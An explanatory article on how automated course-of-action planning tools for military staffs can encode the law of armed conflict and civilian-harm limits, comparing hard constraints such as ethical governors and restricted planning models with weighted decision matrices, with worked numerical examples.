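# Ethical constraints in automated course-of-action planning for military commanders

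## How a staff develops and compares courses of action

A course of action is one complete way of carrying out a mission, including who does what, where, when and why. In Western armed forces, a staff of officers normally develops several, tests and compares them, and recommends one to the commander, who decides. Software can now draft options, simulate them and score the results. Developers of such software have to decide how it should treat harm to civilians, the law of armed conflict, and orders that restrict a force's use of weapons. The software aids planning but leaves the decision to a human, unlike weapons that select their own targets.

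The staff procedure is older than the software, and the places where ethical limits can go are mostly places in that procedure.

### The planning sequence

The US Army's planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and writing orders. The process takes practice, and the Army handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) is meant to reverse bad trends that observers had noted in training exercises. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), in force since June of that year, divides much the same work into seven activities with slightly different boundaries.

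Near the start, the planning group carries out mission analysis to work out what the higher commander wants, what the situation allows, and what limits the commander's freedom of action. Staffs divide these limits into constraints (things the force must do) and restraints (things it must not do). According to NATO, the limits can come from international law, treaties, the mandate for the operation and the caveats of troop-contributing nations, as well as from shortages of time, space and forces. The group also drafts its first requests for rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and how military units may use force.

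The commander then issues planning guidance, which broadly describes the options the commander wants to see and sets the criteria for choosing among them. If time is very short, the commander can tell the staff to develop a single course of action and skip the comparison. Time is usually short. As a rule of thumb, a headquarters that plans in sequence with its subordinates should use no more than a third of the time available and leave them the rest.

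Intelligence officers first estimate the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Small teams then draft tentative options for their own force. The staff tests these for viability and reviews the viable ones with the commander, who can reject some, add others or change parts of them.

The staff then analyses the options, mainly by wargaming them. Officers play each option move by move, ideally against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. NATO warns that the results neither validate nor invalidate an option, and that staffs should treat them as data points about risk and opportunity. The same warning seems to apply when a computer plays an option ten thousand times, although an average over that many runs looks much more conclusive.

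The staff then compares the options and recommends one. The commander can accept it, accept it with changes, merge two or more options, or have the staff develop a new one. NATO expects the commander to draw on personal experience and judgement as well as the staff's recommendation, and to explain the decision, including which risks the commander is accepting.

In practice, staffs may do less than this. Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, describes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* staffs that habitually produce one directed course of action "with two throwaways". This is an instructor's impression, not a survey finding. A throwaway is typically a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and the commander learns nothing from a comparison against dominated options.

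### Screening criteria and evaluation criteria

Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a page from a training course, distinguishes two sets of criteria for judging options. Doctrine sets the screening criteria, which each option must pass before any comparison. The commander chooses the evaluation criteria, which are used to rank the options that passed. The five screening criteria are nearly the same on both sides of the Atlantic. The short American definitions here come from Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*.

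| NATO's criterion | What the option must satisfy | Marine Corps Association's version |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It is possible with the time, space and resources likely to be at hand, and it fits the operating environment | Feasible: can be done with available time, space and resources |
| Acceptability | Its likely gains justify its expected costs: forces and resources used, casualties, collateral effects, impact on society, probable media reaction | Acceptable: "Worth the cost" |
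| Completeness and compliance | It answers who, what, when, where, why and, up to a point, how; it applies Allied doctrine appropriately | Complete: covers all the tasks |
| Exclusivity | It differs enough from the others for its advantages and disadvantages to stand out | Distinguishable: differs from the others |
| Suitability | It accomplishes the mission and complies with the planning guidance | Suitable: achieves task and purpose |

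The staff must repair or drop an option that fails any one of these criteria, and NATO tells staffs not to show a failed option to the commander. In that sense each criterion is a hard constraint, a limit that other merits cannot offset, so excellent feasibility cannot make up for poor suitability.

Acceptability differs from the other four criteria, which are fairly close to yes-or-no questions. Somebody has to weigh a course of action's gains against its drawbacks and then decide yes or no, and NATO gives no threshold for that decision. Civilian harm is considered here under "collateral effects", one item in a list that also includes media reaction.

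Evaluation criteria vary from one operation to the next. Marine Corps University lists many possible criteria, including speed, logistics, force protection, limits on casualties and "population considerations". In a companion page, *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a commander names six before the wargame begins: tempo, risk, logistic support, political or international considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity, and the potential for friendly casualties. The six don't include civilian casualties, unless these fall under political considerations. If a real commander chose that list, civilian harm would count only at screening, and an option that barely passed would then be rated no lower for it than one that harmed almost nobody.

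### The decision matrix

NATO lets the commander choose how to compare the options. The staff can write free text, use one-word labels such as good, medium and bad, give numerical ratings, or rank the options on each criterion. American staffs commonly put ranks or ratings into a decision matrix, a table with one row per criterion and one column per option. Each criterion has a weight that sets how much it counts toward the total. The staff multiplies each rank or rating by the criterion's weight, then adds up each column to get the option's total.

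Schropfer, an Army captain writing in Army Chemical Review (2016), works through small examples of weighted ranking because he thinks staffs often apply the weights incorrectly. In the simplest example, option A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and second on the other, and option B does the reverse. First place counts as 1 and second as 2, so the lower total wins. If the more important criterion has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, A scores 4 and B scores 5. If the staff swaps the weights by mistake, A scores 5 and B scores 4, and the staff recommends B instead of A.

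A second example has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Rank of A | Rank of B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| More important | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Less important | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 4 | 16 | 17 |

B wins 4 to 5 without weights, and A wins 16 to 17 with them. With two options ranked 1 and 2, the matrix is a weighted vote among the criteria. The gap between the weighted totals equals the weights on the criteria where A ranks first minus the weights on those where B does, which here is 6 − (3 + 2) = 1.

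If the middle criterion is expected civilian harm, and B is expected to harm fewer civilians, A still wins when that criterion has a weight of 3. At a weight of 4 the options tie at 18, and at 5 B wins by 19 to 20. The table's recommendation therefore depends on the weight someone chose for civilian harm. Ranks also hide the size of the difference, since B gets the same one-place advantage whether it would save one life or two hundred.

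A total of this kind is a compensatory score, meaning that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. This causes most of the trouble with weighted ethical criteria. It also fits poorly with NATO's rule for the final recommendation, under which the staff should recommend the option with the highest probability of mission success that stays within the commander's attitude to risk and within acceptable human, materiel and financial costs. The rule sets a limit on human cost, while a decision matrix adds it to the total with the other criteria. A programmer who automates the comparison has to choose between these two methods, which can lead to different recommendations from the same data.

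### Four principles of the law of armed conflict

Four legal principles apply to the choice. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out three of them. The United States signed the Protocol and never ratified it, but the Defense Department's law of war manual also recognises these principles.

**Distinction** requires a force to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct its operations only against combatants and military objectives. In *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of an American guide for officers, Swain and Pierce (2017) call this principle discrimination and treat it as a matter of intention, meaning that noncombatants may never be deliberately attacked. Prisoners and the wounded who no longer resist have the same protection.

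**Military necessity** permits the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, unless the law otherwise forbids it. The principle has restricted force as well as permitted it since the Lieber Code, the orders on conduct in war that President Lincoln issued during the American Civil War. Swain and Pierce quote the Code's rule that military necessity does not permit cruelty, torture to extort confessions, poison, or the wanton destruction of a district.

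**Proportionality** bans an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Under the Protocol, civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and the advantage must be "concrete and direct". Lawyers judge compliance by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

**Precautions in attack** are the duties of those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

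A program can test an option for distinction and proportionality without looking at any other option, but the duty of precautions requires some comparison between options. A proportionate attack can still be unlawful if the staff had a feasible way to gain the same advantage with less harm. A legal filter that checks one option at a time can therefore miss the breach.

### What is unlawful and what is only worse

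Suppose a force has to disable a command post in a town. It could shell the post. It could send infantry to raid it at night, with more danger to the soldiers and less to the residents. Or it could bombard the residential streets until the inhabitants press the enemy to leave. Bombarding the streets makes civilians the target, which no military gain can justify. The shelling and the raid may both be lawful. Whether the raid is a feasible precaution, given the added risk to the troops, is a matter of judgement. If a legal adviser concludes that it is not, the staff still has to choose between two lawful options, and the shelling will probably kill more civilians.

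Swain and Pierce give reasons on both sides of that choice. They write that junior officers need reminding that making combat free of risk is neither their responsibility nor within their power, especially at the expense of legal standards. They also grant that heavy friendly losses damage morale and public support when soldiers blame them on overly restrictive rules of engagement. Their account of proportionality is stricter than the treaty's. As an ethical principle, they say, the likely harm should not outweigh the likely good. The treaty forbids only excessive harm, so an attack could be legal and still fail their ethical test.

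Rules of engagement add restrictions beyond those in the law. A commander may forbid all artillery fire in towns, for reasons of policy or conscience, which would rule out the shelling in the example even though the law allows it. A software designer would treat that order as a hard constraint, like the ban on attacking civilians, except that a higher headquarters can change the order by the next morning. The software also needs a way to compare harm among the remaining options, because a program that can only permit or forbid would treat the shelling and the raid as equal if both were allowed.

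### Where law and ethics enter the sequence

Ethical constraints can first enter the process through the commander's initial planning guidance, which NATO says should cover the applicable legal framework and any known limitations, among other things. Blanding (2025), a retired colonel who teaches at the US Army Command and General Staff College, goes further in *Enhancing Ethical Decision-Making*. He wants commanders to write ethical boundaries into their statement of intent, so that subordinates know which actions are permissible before they start. This is the most convenient point for software, because the limits are in writing before anyone drafts an option.

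When a staff screens courses of action, people usually look for ethics under acceptability, but on NATO's wording a legal ban fits better under suitability. Suitability requires compliance with the planning guidance, and hence with the legal limits in it. Acceptability is a test of whether gains are worth their costs. That test is appropriate for lawful harm, but applying it to unlawful acts implies that a large enough gain could justify anything. A cost-benefit score for acceptability is therefore the wrong place for a designer to enforce the ban on war crimes.

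When the staff compares courses of action, civilian harm affects the ranking only if the commander has made it an evaluation criterion. Blanding describes a less numerical method, the "ethical triangle", which Army teachers use for dilemmas. The officer tests each course of action against principles, then consequences, then virtues, and looks for further alternatives before choosing. Blanding doubts that the Army uses the method much. In more than 32 years of service he never saw a unit emphasise it, and he first encountered it in 2021, as a professor. He argues that accountability and fear of investigation push commanders towards strict adherence to the rules of engagement and away from wider judgement. His evidence is mainly his own career, but if he is right, a staff will find it easier to give a program a list of prohibitions than a considered view about lesser harms.

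Legal review is the fourth point, and its place in the order is the least certain. None of NATO's seven activities is specifically a legal review. The explicit requirement that a plan's arrangements comply with the legal framework, including international humanitarian law, belongs to the last activity, writing the operation plan. The formal request for rules of engagement comes at the same stage, after the commander has chosen a course of action. Lawyers can be involved earlier. The First Additional Protocol obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and the provisional requests for rules of engagement during mission analysis are an obvious opportunity for them to give advice. When a lawyer reviews the options seems to depend a good deal on the headquarters.

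### How software produces options

Outsiders can't easily tell how far armed forces have automated any of this. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a proposal from South Korean defence and university researchers, notes that security rules and commercial secrecy keep most technical details and test results from the public. The underlying techniques are well known, however, and three of them are relevant here.

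One method is search over a planning model. The model describes the situation in a form a program can manipulate, listing units, their positions, and the possible actions, each with its conditions and effects. Moving a battalion across a river, for example, requires fuel and an intact bridge, and leaves the battalion on the far bank. The program builds sequences of actions from the present situation, drops any that break a condition, and stops when it reaches a state in which the mission is accomplished. It can find alternatives by continuing to search. A designer can delete a forbidden action from the list, bar certain states, or penalize plans that enter them. People can read and check the model, an advantage that Park and colleagues also find in older systems built from doctrinal rules. Its weakness is that it may be incomplete, and the program will not avoid a hospital that nobody entered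 in the model.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to plan by playing a simulated battle many times rather than by following hand-written rules for good plans. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts later rewards. A course of action is the sequence of actions the trained policy takes from the current situation, and different training runs or rewards yield different options. A designer who wants the program to spare civilians can block some actions, or can set $r_t = m_t - \lambda h_t$, where $m_t$ is military gain, $h_t$ is civilian harm and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that harm. Because this is again a weighting, a big enough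 gain will outweigh the harm. The policy's choices are also hard to explain afterwards, which Park and colleagues count as a serious obstacle where officers must account for their decisions.

The newest technique is drafting by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An officer gives it the mission, the guidance and a description of the forces and terrain, and it writes courses of action in the format a staff would use, often within seconds. It needs no hand-built list of actions and can take limits in ordinary prose, such as a paragraph of rules of engagement pasted into the request. Because the procedure is this flexible, it doesn't guarantee that a plan is feasible or stays within those limits. Unless a person or another program checks the draft, a fluent plan can send a column over a bridge too weak to carry it or break the pasted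 rules.

All three techniques generate options. Evaluating them is a separate task, often handled by a separate program. For example, a language model might draft three plans, a simulation estimate the casualties, and a weighted matrix rank the results. The effect of an ethical limit depends on which program applies it. If only the evaluator accounts for civilian harm and all three plans shell the town, it will recommend the least harmful shelling, because it can't choose the night raid if that plan was never generated. A hard constraint in the generator keeps forbidden plans from appearing at all, but it also leaves no record of them unless the designer keeps one. By contrast, a human staff that drops an option at screening remembers doing so and can tell a commander who asks.

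## Rules that exclude options

A hard constraint on planning software is a condition that every plan it returns must satisfy. Let $P$ be the set of plans that accomplish the mission from the present situation, and let $\varphi$ be a condition that each plan either meets or fails, such as "no shell lands within 500 metres of the hospital". The planner may return only members of

$$P_\varphi = \{\pi \in P : \varphi(\pi)\ \text{holds}\}$$

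If the planner also scores plans, it returns the highest-scoring member of $P_\varphi$. A plan outside that set stays out however high its score.

### Filters and restricted searches

A designer can enforce the condition with a filter, which tests each plan after the planner has finished, or with a restriction, which changes the planning model so that the search can only produce plans that pass.

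Filters are easier to add because they work with any source of plans, including a language model that the designer can't modify, and the test can be anything that gives a yes or a no, such as a distance check on a map or a lawyer's review of the draft. The rejected plans still exist, so the staff can see what they give up by applying a rule. But a filter can reject every plan on the list even when acceptable plans exist. Suppose one workable plan in five meets the condition and the generator draws three plans at random. All three fail with a probability of $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. Drafts from the same generator also tend to resemble each other, which makes an empty list even more likely.

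A restricted search avoids this problem, and it saves time by abandoning a half-built plan as soon as it breaks the rule. But the designer has to express the rule in the facts and actions of the planning model, so the lawyer can't write it. The rule can also make the search bigger. For example, "No convoy uses the same road twice" requires the model to include which roads convoys have used. Every extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of situations the program may have to consider, so ten extra variables can multiply that number by up to 1,024.

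After filtering, "no plan found" therefore means only that none of the drafts passed. After an exhaustive search of a restricted model, it means that no plan in the model can pass, so more drafting won't help.

### The ethical governor

The best-known early filter was designed for an armed robot. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component, the governor, that checks each proposed use of lethal force against the law of war and the rules of engagement before the robot can act. The Georgia Tech team, funded by the US Army Research Office, tried the governor on a simulated drone. The governor's way of storing and applying rules would also suit a planning aid.

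Each rule is a short record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a legal origin, a description in plain English, an on/off flag, and a logical formula. In the rule for cultural property, the formula applies the prohibition when the drone has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules of engagement last for one mission, while rules from the law of war carry over from mission to mission and require a special "two-key" permission to change.

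The governor checks the prohibitions first, and any that applies blocks the strike. If none applies, it looks for a rule that obliges the robot to attack, because the absence of a prohibition isn't enough to permit a strike. If it finds one, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with the least collateral damage. When it blocks a strike, it reports the rule responsible so that the robot or its operator can plan again.

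In one demonstration, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Both demonstrations assumed that the drone identified everything correctly. Nallur (2020) surveyed the field in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* and found no experiments on how well such robots performed in difficult situations. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the design: "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback."

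### Mission orders that software can check

In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (2017), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School proposed adding no-fly zones, time limits and permission requirements to the orders for unmanned vehicles, in a format that both officers and software can read. This is closer to staff planning, because a human writes the plan and a program checks it before anyone carries it out.

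An order in this format is a flow chart of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or "constraint", which usually means that continuing would break a limit. The constraint outcome has its own next step, such as holding position and waiting for instructions.

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) traces the format's simplicity to work on two underwater robots. In the 1990s, Phoenix used a rich form of logic meant to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning, and the team concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such a mission correct. The orders for its successor, Aries, had a finite number of possible outcomes, so the team could check all of them.

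To check an order, software translates it into the mission execution ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. One relation links a vehicle to a goal it can execute, and another links a vehicle to a constraint it can identify, meaning that it can recognise an imminent breach. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) write in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that the software can then prove that the vehicles will comply with the constraints however the mission is carried out.

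The proof depends on some large assumptions. Text and diagrams for developers and commanders, rather than the model itself, define each constraint and the signs of an imminent breach. The team also assumes that the vehicle can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise a breach coming, and that whoever wrote the mission has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The check could still expose an order that sends out a vehicle unable to recognise one of its own constraints, but it can't show that the vehicle will recognise, for example, a hospital.

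The ontology language causes a further problem because it treats missing information as unknown rather than false. If a rule requires every strike to have a human authoriser and an order omits one, the software infers that an unnamed authoriser exists instead of reporting an error. In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues were exploring a different checking language to avoid such inferences.

In the hardest of the 2020 report's four naval scenarios, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. If a robot swarm reacts at once, it attacks the ship, which is a war crime. Under the constrained orders, a human must first confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. Without that authorisation, the robots report the threat and search for the real attacker. The same team wrote both the trick and the orders, so the exercise mostly illustrates the logic. The requirement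 for human permission protects the ship, but a human who sees only the same false signals might give that permission.

### Three principles in one planning model

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) give the clearest formal account of a restricted search in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. They write $\Pi$ for a planning model and define an operator $\times$ such that every plan for $\Pi \times \varphi$ is a plan for $\Pi$ that also satisfies the constraint $\varphi$. The designer assigns a utility to each action and fact about the world, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. The operator then produces a different restricted model for each of three ethical principles.

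The worked example is the trolley problem, in which a train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1. The final state is worth −5 + 1 = −4 if nobody pulls the lever and 5 − 1 = 4 if someone does.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Change to the model | Do nothing | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
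| Deontological | it contains no inherently bad action | Delete the bad actions | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | it ends in the best reachable state | Make that state the goal | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Do no harm | it causes no bad fact that holds at the end | Record which bad facts the plan has caused, and bar them from the final state | Permissible | Impermissible |

The deontological model permits both plans only because neither action has a negative utility. If the designer had given pulling the lever a negative utility, the model would have ruled out the plan that includes it.

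None of the three principles matches the law of armed conflict. For example, a force could shell the command post in the town, raid it at night, or attack it indirectly by bombarding the residential streets. A deontological model would exclude the bombardment if the designer marked it as bad, and would then treat the shelling and the raid as equal. A do-no-harm model would exclude any plan that kills even one civilian, which is far stricter than the law. A utilitarian model would forbid the shelling whenever the raid ends better, even if both are lawful. It would also forbid the mission altogether if the best reachable state is one in which the mission isn't accomplished, because the algorithm then returns "impermissible" without searching for the best plan that succeeds. The utilitarian algorithm can also be slow, because in the worst case it has to try all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ yes-or-no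 facts, which is more than a million for 20 facts.

### Principles2Plan

All of these systems need somebody to write the rules. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to write the first draft. The user uploads a planning model, describes the starting situation and names some broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The language model proposes specific rules and gives reasons for them. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each rule's ethical features from 1 to 5. The language model then turns the rules into planning code, the user checks the code, and a standard planner produces a plan. The program displays this plan beside the one the same planner produces without the rules, so the user can see what difference the rules made. The built-in examples cover driverless cars, care of the elderly, and firefighting and rescue.

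The rules end up as action costs, so they aren't hard constraints. A planner that minimises total cost will break a rule whenever doing so lowers the total. If crossing hospital grounds adds 5 to a plan's cost and taking the road around them adds 7, the planner crosses the grounds. A very high cost for breaking a rule acts like a hard limit as long as some plan complies. If none does, the planner still returns the plan with the lowest cost, even though it breaks a rule.

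Zhong and colleagues report earlier tests of the method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open language model from January 2025. The generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity, and code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. The similarity measure, Sentence-BERT, converts texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so texts with similar content score close to 1. It doesn't measure whether a rule is right, or whether the model has left out an important one. It can also give a high score to rules with opposite meanings, such as "convoys may pass the clinic" and "convoys may not pass the clinic", because they differ by only one word.

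The code figure means more than one attempt in six failed. Zhong and colleagues don't define success, and code that runs can still encode the wrong rule. Neither figure measures how often the final plan respected the principle the user started with. Zhong and colleagues call the results "not exceptional" and rely on the user to catch mistakes. To do that, the user has to read planning code, which few commanders can do. Newer models would probably fail less often at the code. It is harder to tell whether they would write better rules because, as Nallur notes, machine ethics has no generally accepted test cases.

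### Protected places and excessive harm

Some limits can be coded almost word for word. If a plan puts shells at points $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the protected sites are at $s_1, s_2, \dots$, every $x_i$ must be at least a distance $r$ from every $s_j$. Anyone can check this on a map. The rule depends on an accurate list of sites, and it is cruder than the law. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning, but the rule would still forbid shelling it. Most staffs would probably accept a rule that errs towards protecting too much.

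A rule against "excessive" civilian harm is much harder to code. The obvious formula is $h \le k\,m$, where $h$ is expected civilian harm, $m$ is anticipated military advantage, and $k$ is the most harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The law provides neither a unit for $m$ nor a value for $k$.

The governor's prototype avoided this problem by using a table. It graded the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5 and the collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. At grade 1 it permitted no collateral damage, at grade 2 low damage, at grades 3 and 4 medium damage, and at grade 5 high damage. Arkin and colleagues called these values purely hypothetical. A program can apply such a table exactly, but somebody must first make the proportionality judgement by deciding what counts as medium damage and whether a target is a 2 or a 3. The table also seems to set no upper limit on harm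 for a grade 5 target, because "high" is the top category.

Nallur concludes that no known governor could determine whether a response is proportional. He also considers distinction hard to reduce to constraints, since somebody must first judge whether the target is military.

A commander can still set a numerical limit, such as a cap on expected civilian deaths, and software can enforce it. But the cap doesn't test whether an attack is proportionate. A cap of eight would allow an attack on one empty truck that is expected to kill six civilians.

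### Limits under uncertainty

Even a plain number leaves something to decide, because nobody knows in advance how many people a plan will kill. Suppose option X causes 10 civilian deaths for certain. Option Y has a 5% chance of causing 150 and otherwise causes none, so its mean is 0.05 × 150 = 7.5. Which option passes depends on the form of the limit:

| Limit on civilian deaths | Option X | Option Y |
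|---|---|---|
| Expected number at most 8 | Fails (10) | Passes (7.5) |
| Chance of more than 20 at most 1% | Passes (0%) | Fails (5%) |
| Chance of any at most 10% | Fails (100%) | Passes (5%) |
| Never more than 20 | Passes (10) | Fails (150) |

A commander who asks the staff to keep civilian deaths low could mean any of these. A designer who imposes both the cap of 8 and the 1% rule to be safe excludes both options.

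The First Additional Protocol refers to harm that "may be expected", which doesn't settle whether a planning system should consider only the mean predicted harm. A reasonable commander would also foresee a one-in-twenty chance of killing 150 people, but a programmer could easily interpret the phrase as the mean alone.

The better form may depend on how often the decision recurs. Over a hundred such decisions, always choosing X causes 1,000 deaths, while always choosing Y causes 750 on average, although the chance of at least one disaster is over 99%. A headquarters that sets policy for a whole campaign therefore has some reason to consider the mean. In a single decision, Y causes either no deaths or 150, never the mean of 7.5, and a commander may reasonably refuse that gamble.

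Limits on rare events are also harder to check. If software estimates Y's risk from 20 simulated runs, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that no run includes the disaster, and Y then passes every test in the table. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 1%, a staff needs about 300 runs with no occurrence, assuming the simulation has the odds right.

### When no option passes

Every extra rule makes it more likely that no option is left. This wasn't a problem for the governor, because the robot could always hold its fire. But a staff can't assume that inaction is harmless. If enemy guns are shelling a town, leaving them alone also leads to deaths, and an empty list of options doesn't help the commander choose.

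One remedy, when every available plan breaks a rule, is to choose the least unethical plan. Nallur describes a 2016 project by Dennis and colleagues whose program does this for an unmanned aircraft, based on a priority order of the rules. They checked the aircraft's plans with model checking, which tests a mathematical model of the system against stated properties. The commander always gets a plan this way, but the program would recommend an unlawful one if all the others broke higher-ranked rules.

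For military planning, it seems better to separate the rules by who can change them. The software should never relax the ban on attacking civilians, but if the rules exclude every option, planners may have reason to ask a higher headquarters for wider rules of engagement, revise the mission or draft more options.

The staff also needs to know which rule excluded an option. If no plan can satisfy both the user's request and the ethical principle, the software of Krarup and colleagues drops the principle, solves the problem again, and explains what is wrong with the resulting plan. It also distinguishes a single reason sufficient to reject a plan from the full list of its faults. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is enough to reject it, so a staff told of only one could fix it and still have the plan rejected. The method is risky because it produces a complete but forbidden plan, which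 somebody in a hurry might use.

### The case for hard limits

Defenders of hard limits can accept these difficulties and still prefer limits to scores. Their main argument is that people can inspect limits. In the 2017 paper, Brutzman and colleagues argue that when software can test every path through an order, one legally accountable person can understand the order before authorising it.

There is some evidence that people can understand rules of this sort, though it comes from an easier task than the one officers face in reading forty rules of engagement. Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the 245 who completed the questionnaire in a plausible time. Each read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. They then predicted its verdict on another case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man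 off a bridge. Predictions after the utilitarian explanation differed significantly from those after the other two, so participants had evidently learned something about how the robot judged. Adding an explanation of the verdict on the other option made no significant difference.

The same paper's prose defines a bad action as one with a utility below zero, but its formal definition reverses the inequality. A program that followed the formula would delete the good actions and keep the bad ones. A careful reader can spot this error in a minute by reading the definition, whereas a similar mistake in a trained network would be much harder to find.

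Hard limits also hold when time is short. A tired staff can't trade away a no-strike zone for a tempting military gain, and a computer can check a plan against a list of zones almost instantly. Proofs about complicated rules take longer. Nallur reports that Dennis and colleagues needed four days to verify four properties of their aircraft. Rules of engagement can change overnight, so a staff may have to use a new rule before anyone has verified it.

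Defenders also point out that a hard limit can send a case to a human. A program that scores options always ranks at least one highest, so it has no natural point at which to refer the decision to a person. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype "responsibility advisor" they built for lethal systems and examine what follows if operators can override the limits. Arkin told Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage illegal engagements. For a planning staff, referring a case to the commander works only if the software reports which rule each option failed and the commander still has time to act.

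## Ethical cost as one criterion in a weighted comparison

Several options often satisfy the hard limits, and planning software then needs a way to rank them. One way is a compensatory score that includes civilian harm as a criterion. Defence analysts can't add up costs and benefits in money because, as *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) points out, no market sets a price for a unit of deterrence or security. Somebody has to decide how much gain on one objective makes up for a given loss on another, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls a value trade-off.

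### The weighted sum and its assumptions

A weighted sum gives each option $a$ the total

$$V(a) = w_1 v_1(a) + w_2 v_2(a) + \dots + w_n v_n(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is the option's score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. Because casualties and probabilities come in different units, software usually rescales each criterion so that the worst option on the list scores 0, the best scores 1, and the others fall in proportion between them:

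$$v_i(a) = \frac{x_i(a) - x_i^{\text{worst}}}{x_i^{\text{best}} - x_i^{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $x_i(a)$ is the raw figure, such as the expected number of deaths.

This method treats every extra unit as equally important. That is easy to defend for civilian deaths, since the fortieth person killed matters as much as the first. It is more doubtful for a commander's own casualties, because a company that has lost 45 of its 120 soldiers may be unable to fight the next day. A UK government guide for civil policy, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated in 2024), accepts a linear scale as a shortcut and leaves curved scales to a fuller version of the method.

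A weighted sum also assumes that the value of a change on one criterion doesn't depend on the others. A commander might think eight civilian deaths worse in an attack with a 10% chance of success than in one with a 90% chance, because the eight would probably die for nothing. The sum deducts the same amount in both cases. Analysts can sometimes detect this problem when an expert who is asked to score an option answers "it depends".

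Overlapping criteria also distort the total. If a matrix lists civilian deaths, media reaction and popular support separately, one death may count three times, giving civilian harm more than its assigned weight.

### Four plans compared

In this invented example, a staff has four plans and treats its estimates as certain.

| Option | Chance of success | Own casualties | Civilian deaths | Success, scaled | Own casualties, scaled | Civilian deaths, scaled |
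|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 45 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 5 | 15 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.70 | 50 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

B dominates D, since it is more likely to succeed and costs fewer lives on both sides. No other option is dominated. The totals under two sets of weights are:

| Weights (success / own casualties / civilian deaths) | A | B | C | D |
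|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-heavy: 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | **0.70** | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Civilian-heavy: 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.53 | **0.71** | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Plan A ranks first under the mission-heavy weights, and plan B ranks first under the civilian-heavy weights. If the weights for success and own casualties stay in the ratio 5 to 3, B overtakes A when the weight on civilian deaths passes about 0.28. A hard cap of 10 civilian deaths would also lead to B, because no other plan meets it.

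The effect of the weights is easier to see as an exchange rate between civilian deaths and own casualties. Under the civilian-heavy weights, each civilian death lowers the total by 0.4 ÷ 32 = 0.0125, and each own casualty lowers it by 0.2 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.0044, so one civilian death counts as much as 2.8 own casualties. Under the mission-heavy weights, it counts as slightly less than one own casualty. A commander can dispute these ratios much more easily than weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so it would make sense for software to display them.

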